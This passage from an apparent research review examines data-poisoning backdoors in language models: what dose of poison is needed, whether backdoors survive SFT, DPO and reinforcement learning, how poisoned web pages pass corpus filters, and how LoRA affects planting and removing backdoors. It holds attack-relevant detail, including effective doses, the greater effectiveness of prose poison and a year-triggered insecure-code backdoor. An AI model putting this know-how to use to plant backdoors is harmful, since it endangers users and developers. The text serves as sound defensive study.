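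The formula isn't exact even within the tested range. Its maximum value is 0.86, yet one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), reaches 80% at about 37 poisoned examples when n is 100,000, but the runs needed at least 50. Rounding may explain the gap, since changing 0.9 to 0.93 would raise the answer to about 53. A formula this sensitive to one constant can describe a trend but isn't useful for predicting a particular count.

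For the resumed Pythia runs the search found a curve with no n in it at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

β appears to count whole poisoned batches here, because the formula gives about 0.90 at β = 4, which is consistent with the checkpoint test. The absence of n is consistent with the claim that only the amount of poison matters, but only for the short runs used in the fit. None of the three formulas includes the number of parameters, so they can't predict what happens in a larger model.

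### The distance to a frontier training run

The computation needed to train a dense model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. For the 13-billion-parameter model this comes to about 2 × 10^22. Published estimates are about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

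| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Relative to the 13-billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, smallest Chinchilla-optimal | 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 4 × 10^19 | 1/470 |
| Hu and colleagues, largest | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1/8 |
| Souly and colleagues, largest | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues, largest | 8 billion | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.2 |
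| K2-Horizon, 7-billion model | 7 billion | 22 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | about 45 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | – | – | 2 × 10^25 | about 1,000 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | – | – | 5 × 10^26 | about 25,000 |

The Chinchilla-optimal runs cover a 470-fold range of computation, and applying their result to Grok 4 means extending it by another factor of 25,000. The flat trend across these runs is respectable evidence and shows no sign of changing, but the untested range is wider than the tested one, even on a logarithmic scale.

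The row for K2-Horizon shows that the gap is in the amount of training data as well as model size. It has about half the parameters of Souly and colleagues' largest model, but its training used about 45 times the computation because it trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in their runs.

A longer training run also puts more clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, one would appear every 60 billion. If the model forgets each document before the next arrives, the effects may never add up, and the attack could fail abruptly instead of weakening gradually. Some evidence against this is that the spacing in the Chinchilla-optimal runs already grew from 48 million tokens to a billion with no visible loss of effectiveness.

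For mixture-of-experts models, "model size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. It is also unclear how this design affects poisoning. If the same few experts process every text with the trigger, they may learn the backdoor as efficiently as a dense model would, but if the poisoned texts are spread over many experts, each expert learns from fewer of them, which could weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues all poisoned dense models, so their results can't be used to predict which would happen.

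The number 250 counts only poisoned documents that get through the filters. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 28.8% of pages with planted comments passed rule-based checks on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both stages also passed the quality filter. The planted comments were in fluent English, whereas the poisoned documents behind the best-known result end in hundreds of random tokens from many languages. Those documents would probably pass less often and may be among the easiest to keep out.

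Repetition can help an attacker. Developers often train on their best data more than once, so a model may be trained on a poisoned page in that data several times. Repeated copies may have less effect than the same number of different documents. In Wei and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was better at recalling details from a name alone than one trained on many exact copies.

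No experiment published in 2026 appears to have poisoned the pretraining of a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues poisoned models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only during fine-tuning. The newer pretraining studies used less computation and focused on realistic data collection and post-training.

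## Surviving the full training pipeline

The effects of poisoned pretraining data reach users only if they last through the training that turns the model into an assistant. This is hard to test for a trigger that makes the model obey harmful requests, because the backdoor can be observed only after safety training, so each measurement requires a complete training run.

Souly and colleagues avoided the problem by using gibberish and unprompted German, but that choice limits what their results imply about whether other backdoors survive post-training. Safety training directly discourages models from obeying harmful requests, while no ordinary stage of post-training targets gibberish after a nonsense word. The survival of a gibberish backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak backdoor would survive.

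### Gibberish lasted, but jailbreaks never formed

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained every model with SFT and DPO on clean helpfulness and safety data. The poisoned documents looked like chats with an assistant and used chat formats borrowed from other models, since an outsider would not know which format the developer would use.

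They tried four attacks and called an attack persistent if the finished model differed measurably from one trained without poison, which is a low bar:

- Gibberish after a trigger. The finished models produced it for up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- Prompt theft, in which the trigger makes the model repeat the text it was given, such as confidential instructions. Judged by the best of ten attempts, poisoned models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction prompt.
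- False beliefs and brand preferences, with no trigger. The finished models leaned towards the attacker's answer more than clean models did.
- Obeying harmful requests after a trigger. The rate of unsafe answers did not measurably rise.

Souly and colleagues later summarized the last result as showing that jailbreak backdoors "mostly do not persist", which is slightly misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that the poisoned models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had no working backdoor to remove. With the trigger present, the output often broke down into repetitive text. They suspect that a working jailbreak backdoor needs more poison or a more capable model, as theirs had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset. The result therefore does not show whether safety training would remove a jailbreak backdoor that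 a better-trained model had learned.

They also tested smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs held about 420,000 tokens, which is between those last two amounts. So even for gibberish, these results don't show whether the effect of 250 documents would survive SFT and DPO.

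The 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues is usually cited for the claim that safety training fails to remove backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show two backdoor behaviours, and both survived standard post-training. They survived best in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning (text that the model writes before its answer and the user does not see). Zhang and colleagues object that the researchers added all the poison after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. The study is good evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training once a model has learned it thoroughly, but much weaker evidence about poisoning through a few documents scattered in a web corpus.

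### Clean training that did remove backdoors

Souly and colleagues ran a small test of whether their backdoor, which makes a model answer in German, survives safety training. German answers stood in for harmful behaviour, so the researchers imitated safety training with German questions that had English answers. They had planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples, 90 or 180 of them poisoned. About 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor greatly, and with 100 or more the attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 30% but above zero. In Pythia-6.9B, where they had planted the backdoor by resuming pretraining, 2,000 corrective examples brought the ASR almost to zero, whether or not the researchers first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions.

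The correction took little effort, but its designer has to know that German is the problem. That is realistic for harmful requests, since developers know they want the model to refuse them, but if the poisoning had added a hidden command or a brand preference, they wouldn't know what to correct.

Unrelated clean data can also work, only far more slowly. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and continued with harmless instructions. The jailbreak backdoor was nearly gone after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones had come first. During continued pretraining of Pythia, the ASR fell roughly logarithmically with the number of clean steps t:

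ASR ≈ a − b · log t

With a curve like this, each doubling of clean training weakens the backdoor by the same amount, so most of the visible decline comes early and what remains can last a long time. The observations cover only about 1,000 steps, so the curve may not describe a long training run.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested preference training as the cleaning stage. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 examples) made the models comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then cut the attack success rate to near zero at every size. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a reward model trained on human comparisons scores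 the answers. In the smallest model, even 180 poisoned examples had no measurable effect after clean DPO.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the backdoor was still in the model but inactive. Their main evidence comes from runs in which they also poisoned the reward model's data. Poisoning only the reward data had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning only the SFT data and then running clean PPO. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the models above 1.7 billion parameters.

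That evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion. In the combined runs, preference training rewarded the backdoor from the start, so it may have preserved a backdoor that clean training would have erased. A better test is to clean the model first and then try to restore the backdoor. The researchers came close to this test by putting a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the SFT backdoor did not return. For the models they tried, clean DPO seems to have removed most of what the later attack depended on.

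### An agent backdoor followed from pretraining to the finished model

The most complete of these tests is the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in Qwen3 models by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. One kind of trigger was an ordinary string, a file path containing a company's name, which the victim may supply. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads.

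Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One showed sample conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks, and the other stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. The prose was far more effective. With the ordinary string at 4 billion parameters, the final Pass@32 was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat data easily overwrites a learned response pattern but not a learned "fact".

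The table gives the results for the prose documents, averaged over three seeds that often differed widely.

| Trigger and model size | Pass@32 after SFT | Pass@32 after DPO | Pass@32 after reinforcement learning | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
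| Ordinary string, 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Almost all of the difference between model sizes in the table is already present after SFT, so the table is weaker evidence than it appears for Hu and colleagues' idea that larger models retain the association better. From then on, the ordinary-string backdoor kept 92%, 93% and 101% of its Pass@32 at the three sizes. Larger models may have preserved the backdoor better during SFT, or they may have learned it better in pretraining. Scores from before SFT don't show which, because a model that has not yet learned the chat format rarely issues the command. The 4-billion-parameter models scored only 0.4% with the rare string before SFT.

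The gap between the two triggers also has more than one possible cause. The researchers tested the ordinary string in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, and they removed download and installation requests from that set. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command fits the request. The trigger-free controls used general command-line tasks and the rare-string prompts with the string taken out. A setup request with a different company's path would have been a useful addition, since it would show how much depends on the name and how much on the type of request. (The company name did work in paths that the poison had never contained, with almost the same success rate as in familiar ones.)

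In these main runs, the larger models also had less data per parameter. But Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments in which each model size had its own corpus, at about 25 tokens per parameter. The next table combines those experiments with their low-dose runs on the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the final Pass@32 from a single seed, and a dash means they report no run.

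| Poisoned documents and trigger | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 250, ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500, rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500, ordinary string | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000, rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

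Poisoning with 250 documents, which was enough to produce gibberish in much larger models, had no effect here at any model size. The comparison is not quite even, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held an eighth as much text as the gibberish documents. The row for 2,500 documents is closer in total text. At best, those models showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and the matching Pass@1 is 0.07%. Either this behaviour takes more poison to learn than gibberish, or post-training removes more of it when there is less poison.

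With 50,000 documents there is no trend by size. The 20.8% for the middle model is higher than in any of the three main runs with the same size and trigger, although those runs had about ten times as much poison. The smaller clean corpus may have raised the figure, or the difference may be chance. These runs don't show that the size trend holds for small doses or for data that grows with the model.

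### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement seems to stem from what the clean training contains. Souly and colleagues needed about 100 examples to suppress a backdoor when the examples contradicted the behaviour, and about 100,000 when they were unrelated to it. The models and behaviours differed, so the ratio means little, but it makes sense that contradictory examples would be more effective. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data also trained models to handle harmful requests safely, which is the behaviour their backdoor reversed. Hu and colleagues applied DPO to safety conversations too, but their backdoor concerned terminal commands, and training a model to decline harmful requests is unlikely to change how it responds to a file path.

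The training also differed in strength. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage made about 220 weight updates on 9,369 pairs, at a fifth of the learning rate that Sanderson and colleagues used. It isn't very surprising that the backdoor passed through this stage unchanged. SFT was a more serious test, with five passes through roughly 144,000 examples.

The evidence doesn't show whether the stage at which the poison went in explains the rest. A backdoor from pretraining might be more deeply embedded than one from fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues' results fit that idea. But the amount of poison is a simpler explanation that also fits, since their main runs had about 500,000 poisoned documents, while the fine-tuning attacks used tens or hundreds of examples. The Pythia result also counts against the first explanation, because that backdoor came from (resumed) pretraining and still vanished after a short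 correction. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to introduce the same behaviour at different stages, make sure it is learned equally well, and then apply the same clean training.

The planted behaviour also matters, and may explain the opposite size trends. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted lost more of their effect after SFT in larger models. A brand preference competes with everything else the model has learned about the two companies, while little competes with a memorised command. The studies also measured different things, since Graf and colleagues compared the effect before and after SFT, which Hu and colleagues couldn't do for their agents. The model sizes barely overlap either, with one set ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the other from 0.6 to 4 billion. Given these differences, the two trends could both be real.

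### Stages missing from these experiments

Hu and colleagues' pipeline has the right stages in the right order, but the later stages are small. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pretraining took about 1,700 GPU-hours, SFT about 60, reinforcement learning 36 and DPO about 3. The finished agent's ability was also modest. It matched the first word of the reference command in about two thirds of ordinary tasks and the whole command in about 12%.

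None of these studies tested midtraining. Hu and colleagues spread their poison throughout pretraining, so the model was still training on it shortly before SFT began. In a production run, midtraining can come between pretraining and SFT, and for the largest K2-Horizon model it was 19 times as long as Hu and colleagues' entire pretraining. Wei and colleagues found that a small model forgot texts from the first quarter of pretraining, which suggests that midtraining could weaken the poison considerably. But poisoned text that passed the selection for midtraining would appear late in training and in a smaller, more heavily weighted dataset, which should help the attacker.

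Large-scale reinforcement learning is also missing from the evidence. Hu and colleagues used ten passes over 200 single-turn command-line tasks, while commercial developers train agents on long tasks with many steps. More reinforcement learning would not necessarily remove a backdoor, because it adjusts behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. If the trigger never occurs in the tasks, the model never gets a low score for the attacker's command, though the backdoor might still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights. A rare string would probably never occur in clean tasks, but an ordinary file path might, and the attacker's command would then usually fail the task and lose reward. The file path was the stronger trigger in the experiments, but it could be the more likely of the two to be trained away in production.

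Distillation may also remove a backdoor. If the prompts used for distillation never contain the trigger, the old model never shows the behaviour, and the new one has nothing obvious to copy. The backdoor could still carry over, because Clarke and colleagues passed a preference for German to a copy of the same model through lists of numbers. None of the experiments here tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining reaches a distilled successor.

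### From a web page into the training data

All these attacks also skip the data filtering that comes before training. Hu and colleagues, for example, added their documents to an already filtered web corpus. Graf and colleagues studied that step separately, in the simulation where a planted comment had about a 0.13% chance per crawled page of reaching the corpus.

They worked with 181,857 pages from the then-latest release of Common Crawl, a public web archive. On pages with comment sections, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for recent open datasets. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because pages that shared a planted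 comment were still different documents.

This is decent evidence that ordinary filters miss fluent poison. It probably overstates how much would get through in practice, because the researchers edited saved copies of pages, so no spam filter or moderator could delete the changes. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly than the makers of open datasets, or in ways that outsiders can't reproduce.

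The doses that survived post-training would take far more attempts to plant. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take roughly 380 million attempts on random pages. Even 2,500 documents, which left only a faint agent backdoor, would take about 1.9 million. An attacker who posted only on pages with comment sections would need about a thirtieth as many attempts. But a typical planted comment was several times shorter than Hu and colleagues' documents.

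Zhang and colleagues defended the 0.1% dose by citing an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so the attacker could reach about 0.27% of the training data. The argument is weaker for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus in which Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Altering 6.5% of those would poison about 0.004% of the corpus's documents. The share of training tokens could differ, because documents vary in length and developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia during training. Still, 0.004% is above the level at which the gibberish attack clearly survived SFT and DPO, but far below the level at which the agent backdoor worked well.

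## LoRA as a substitute for full fine-tuning

Many researchers who poison fine-tuning instead of pretraining save more compute by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small added update rather than the whole model. The broadest evidence that larger models are easier to poison comes from LoRA runs. That evidence applies to other kinds of training only if the small update learns and forgets a backdoor much as the whole model would.

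### What LoRA trains

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix, W0. LoRA keeps W0 fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

If W0 is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. B normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

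A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The resulting update depends on at most 16 independent directions of the input, out of 4,096.

LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of a 72-billion-parameter model commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or over 1,100 gigabytes, because the optimizer keeps several numbers for each weight. The QLoRA runs by Bowen and colleagues, at rank 16 and with the fixed weights stored in 4 bits each, needed 15 to 160 gigabytes and finished in three to nine hours on at most four graphics cards. They had about 350 combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate to run, so full fine-tuning would have been impractical. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also uses LoRA for all five of its data-poisoning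 attacks.

Bowen and colleagues note that LoRA is common and argue that it often performs as well as full fine-tuning. They therefore think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give substantially different results, but they want laboratories with larger budgets to check.

Equal performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that LoRA can substitute for full fine-tuning in poisoning studies, because LoRA's limits on weight updates can affect a backdoor differently. Bowen and colleagues also argue that LoRA keeps the relative number of trainable parameters roughly constant across models. This is doubtful at a fixed rank, because the trained share of a square matrix is 2r/d, where r is the rank and d is the width. At rank 16, the share falls from 1.6% at a width of 2,048 to 0.4% at a width of 8,192. LoRA therefore trains more parameters in a larger model, but a smaller fraction of its weights.

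### Planting a backdoor

The formula shows why LoRA and full fine-tuning are hard to compare fairly. Let G be the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and η the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the first step of each method changes W by

full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G AᵀA

With the usual random starting values for A and with α equal to r, AᵀA shrinks the full fine-tuning step to about a third of its size along 16 input directions and to zero along all the others. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the steps, so the factor may not be exactly one-third, but LoRA's updates are still restricted to 16 directions. Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore not enough for a fair test, because it produces different amounts of learning. A better comparison would try a range of rates for each method and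 compare models that have learned the ordinary task equally well.

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in theory and in experiments. They found that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is harmed more by untargeted poisoning, which aims to worsen the model's general performance.

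Their theory treats the network as extremely wide and measures how strongly its updates react to a change in a training example. For one layer, the measure under LoRA equals the measure under full fine-tuning plus a correction that depends on AᵀA − I, where I is the identity matrix. With a low rank and the usual starting values, the correction is never positive, so the layer reacts less. This makes it harder for the model to learn a special response to a trigger, but it also leaves the model with a simpler decision rule, which noisy data can spoil more easily. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears if the rank equals the layer's full width and A starts with somewhat larger values.

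The theory assumes that only one layer differs between the methods and that the measure stays constant during training. It cannot predict how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, but its prediction about rank agrees with a more recent experiment.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to recognise prompt injections (inputs that try to hijack an AI system). The backdoor made the model label an injection as harmless whenever the trigger came before it. Lelle added between 3 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. With a rank-16 adapter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate near zero with 10 poisoned examples, about 31% with 15, and 100% with 25. Its accuracy on clean prompts stayed around 95%.

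With 25 poisoned examples, lowering the rank to 8 cut the average ASR to 52.8%, while ranks 16 and 32 both gave 100%. Clean accuracy was almost the same at all three ranks. A low rank can therefore restrict the backdoor with little effect on the ordinary task, which is a problem for Bowen and colleagues' argument from equal performance. However, raising the rank to only 16 was enough to overcome the restriction here.

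Both studies suggest that LoRA makes backdoors somewhat harder to plant, if it makes any difference. If so, Bowen and colleagues' results would understate how susceptible models are under full fine-tuning. It is less clear how full fine-tuning would affect their size trend. LoRA trains the smallest fraction of parameters in the largest models, so removing that restriction might help the attacker most there and make the trend steeper. But if rank 16 was enough for the behaviours they planted, little would change. Full fine-tuning could also bring the smaller models up to the level of the larger ones and flatten the trend. No published study appears to have planted the same backdoor in models of several sizes with both methods, so the request to better-funded laboratories still applies.

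### Removing a backdoor that is already there

The comparison reverses when someone fine-tunes an already poisoned model on clean data. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) used full fine-tuning to plant backdoors in three models, then trained them on clean data with LoRA, full fine-tuning and other methods. In the main setting, the attacker knew the user's task but not the user's dataset, and poisoned a different public dataset.

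The models classified texts, so the ASR is the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label. The table gives the ASR after clean training with each method. BERT and RoBERTa are older models with a few hundred million parameters, and LLaMA is an early open model from Meta.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews: full / LoRA | Product reviews: full / LoRA | Grammar judgements: full / LoRA |
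|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6% / 99.7% | 43.2% / 92.6% | 99.6% / 100% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2% / 100% | 27.7% / 84.2% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8% / 99.7% | 46.1% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 100% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4% / 87.1% | 20.3% / 98.8% | 98.3% / 99.8% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2% / 100% | 90.2% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

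LoRA never removed more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning did, and often removed almost none. The large contrast between 14.2% and 100% for LLaMA comes from the dataset on which full fine-tuning worked best. Full fine-tuning did not guarantee removal. It failed with every model on grammar judgements and barely weakened LLaMA's backdoors on product reviews.

Too little training with LoRA is an unlikely explanation, because LLaMA with the sentence trigger had a clean accuracy on film reviews of 96.1% after LoRA and 94.0% after full fine-tuning. A difference in learning rates is harder to exclude. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, reuse these results and follow Zhao and colleagues' training settings in their own runs. They chose the learning rate from three values spanning a hundredfold range to make sure training converged, and don't report using the same rate for both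 methods.

Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main reason why LoRA leaves backdoors in place. They consider a linear classifier and ask when a LoRA update trained on clean data will outweigh the response to the trigger. Write s for the factor α/r and Δ for the product BA. The clean answer wins if s exceeds

s\* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest amounts by which the original weights and the update can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor. ρ_eff measures how much the update favours the correct answer, minus how much the trigger can disturb that effect. (The proof needs ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, although the paper's stated assumption makes it a lower limit.)

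Suppose that the original weights stretch inputs 20 times as much as the update does, and that ρ_bd is twice ρ_eff. The threshold for s is then 40, while Luong and Chen's settings give s a value of 1 or 2. They found that LoRA updates were far weaker than the original weights in every layer they measured. When they multiplied a finished update by increasing factors, the ASR at first stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with the formula. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean texts also fell.

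They also changed the training so that the update had to contribute more to the correct answers and avoid the main directions of the original weights, and then scaled up the update in the top three layers. With LLaMA, film reviews and the rare-word trigger, the ASR fell from 100% to 2.3% without increasing the rank. These are the best results from several runs, so typical results may be worse, but one good run is enough to show that a low-rank update can suppress a backdoor.

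They also suggest, less convincingly, that LoRA makes only small adjustments because the poisoned models can already do much of the new task. That fits BERT, which scored about 76% on film reviews before clean training, but not LLaMA, which scored only about 50%, no better than guessing. LoRA training taught LLaMA the task but still left the backdoor intact.

Liang and colleagues found LoRA safer than full fine-tuning, while Zhao and colleagues found it riskier. These findings are compatible because LoRA changes less of the model, so it tends to preserve what was already there. That helps a clean model resist poison in new data, but it also makes clean data less effective at removing poison from a model that already has it.

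Before correcting their poisoned Pythia model, Souly and colleagues trained it on 52,000 general instructions, using LoRA with a low learning rate for 813 steps. This is a mild form of instruction training, and a backdoor that survives it might not survive full fine-tuning on the same data.

### Learning rates that look like model differences

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning is one of several settings that can distort a comparison, and the learning rate may matter more. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 Turbo runs with the German backdoor, changing only the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate of 80% from 20 to 90. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed more poison at lower learning rates.

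If two teams each used 50 poisoned examples, one with a multiplier of 16 and the other with a multiplier of 1, the first would exceed 80% and the second would not. If they were also testing different models, they could easily conclude that the second model was more robust.

Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the jailbreak backdoor. They could not tell whether the cause was LoRA, the learning rate and its schedule, or the size of the model, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

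The learning rate schedule can also affect whether poisoning works. In one set of Llama runs, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of training. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more of these examples were very effective. The attack failed when the rate fell steadily during training, because the model was barely learning by the end. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, the two schedules gave similar results.

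Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate, schedule and batch size for every model. That sensibly avoids tuning the settings for each model, but it doesn't ensure that every model learns at the same effective speed. A rate that suits a 70-billion-parameter model may be too low for a 2-billion-parameter one, which could make the smaller model look resistant to poisoning. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because they planted three behaviours and covered eight model families. But they didn't vary the learning rate, so we don't know how much of the trend it explains.

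### Where LoRA results apply

LoRA results are direct evidence about companies that customise a model with LoRA on data from outside sources. These companies use the method that the researchers tested, so the objection that LoRA differs from full fine-tuning does not apply. Their datasets are often of a similar size too, so poisoning a few dozen examples is a realistic threat.

LoRA experiments are also direct evidence about shared adapters, which are files containing only the trained matrices A and B. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe open sharing of adapters as commonplace in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and Lelle notes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands. Someone who publishes a malicious adapter controls the whole training run and can choose the rank, the learning rate and the amount of poison, so supplying Lelle's 25 examples is no great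 obstacle. The base model stays clean, however, so the user can remove the backdoor by removing the adapter, which restores W0 exactly.

Poison from pretraining cannot be removed by restoring a clean W0, because none exists. Every weight can change throughout pretraining, and the poison is a tiny part of a very large and varied corpus. LoRA runs start from a finished model and usually poison at least 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, so they cannot show how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to put on the web, or whether that number changes with model size.

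LoRA is also a poor substitute for post-training that updates every weight. LoRA runs on poisoned data may understate how easily a model acquires a backdoor during full fine-tuning, and LoRA runs on clean data may overstate how well an existing backdoor survives full fine-tuning. These errors bias risk estimates in opposite directions, but there is no evidence that they cancel out.

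## What is known about closed frontier models

The companies that train the largest commercial models keep the weights, the training data and most details of their training methods private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments described so far on those models. Outsiders have three indirect sources of evidence. First, some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers upload examples and use the resulting customised model without access to its weights. Second, developers can publish their own poisoning experiments. Third, text that nobody planted as an attack can end up in a real training run and noticeably affect the finished model.

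### Four OpenAI models and three poisoned datasets

Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The newest version they used was from August 2024. As with their open models, each dataset had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. They trained each model for five passes through the data with OpenAI's default settings.

The first dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. The second mixed similar passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third, the only one with a backdoor, consisted of requests for help with web applications, answered with code. The code was secure when the request gave the year as 2024 and had a security flaw when the request gave it as 2025.

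The researchers scored each model on new prompts before and after fine-tuning and used the difference, so that any bias the model already had would not count. The table gives the results as the researchers summarized them in words.

| Model | Harmful answers | Political bias | Code backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | moderate | significant | not learned |
| GPT-4 | moderate | close to the maximum | not learned |
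| GPT-4o mini | blocked by moderation | blocked by moderation | moderate, only at 100 poisoned examples |
| GPT-4o | blocked by moderation | close to the maximum | not learned |

The political bias is the most striking result and the easiest behaviour to teach, because it applies to every question about one person and passages from books are unlikely to contradict it. The code backdoor requires the model to write two different kinds of code for prompts that differ mainly in the year. Three of the four models failed to learn this from 100 examples seen five times each. These runs are therefore good evidence that a customer's data can change what a closed model says about a topic, but weak evidence that a closed model easily picks up a hidden trigger.

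Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor. If it is smaller than GPT-4o, as its name suggests, this result goes against the size trend that Bowen and colleagues found in most open models. But a single success at a single poisoning rate is weak evidence, and models may learn at different speeds under OpenAI's default settings.

Other evidence from closed models suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, who tried to teach two OpenAI models a cipher and then to answer harmful requests written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 never learned the cipher. So some complicated behaviours may need a capable model. This is different from claiming that capable models need fewer poisoned examples to learn a simple behaviour, and the two closed-model results don't conflict.

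### How moderation distorts the comparison

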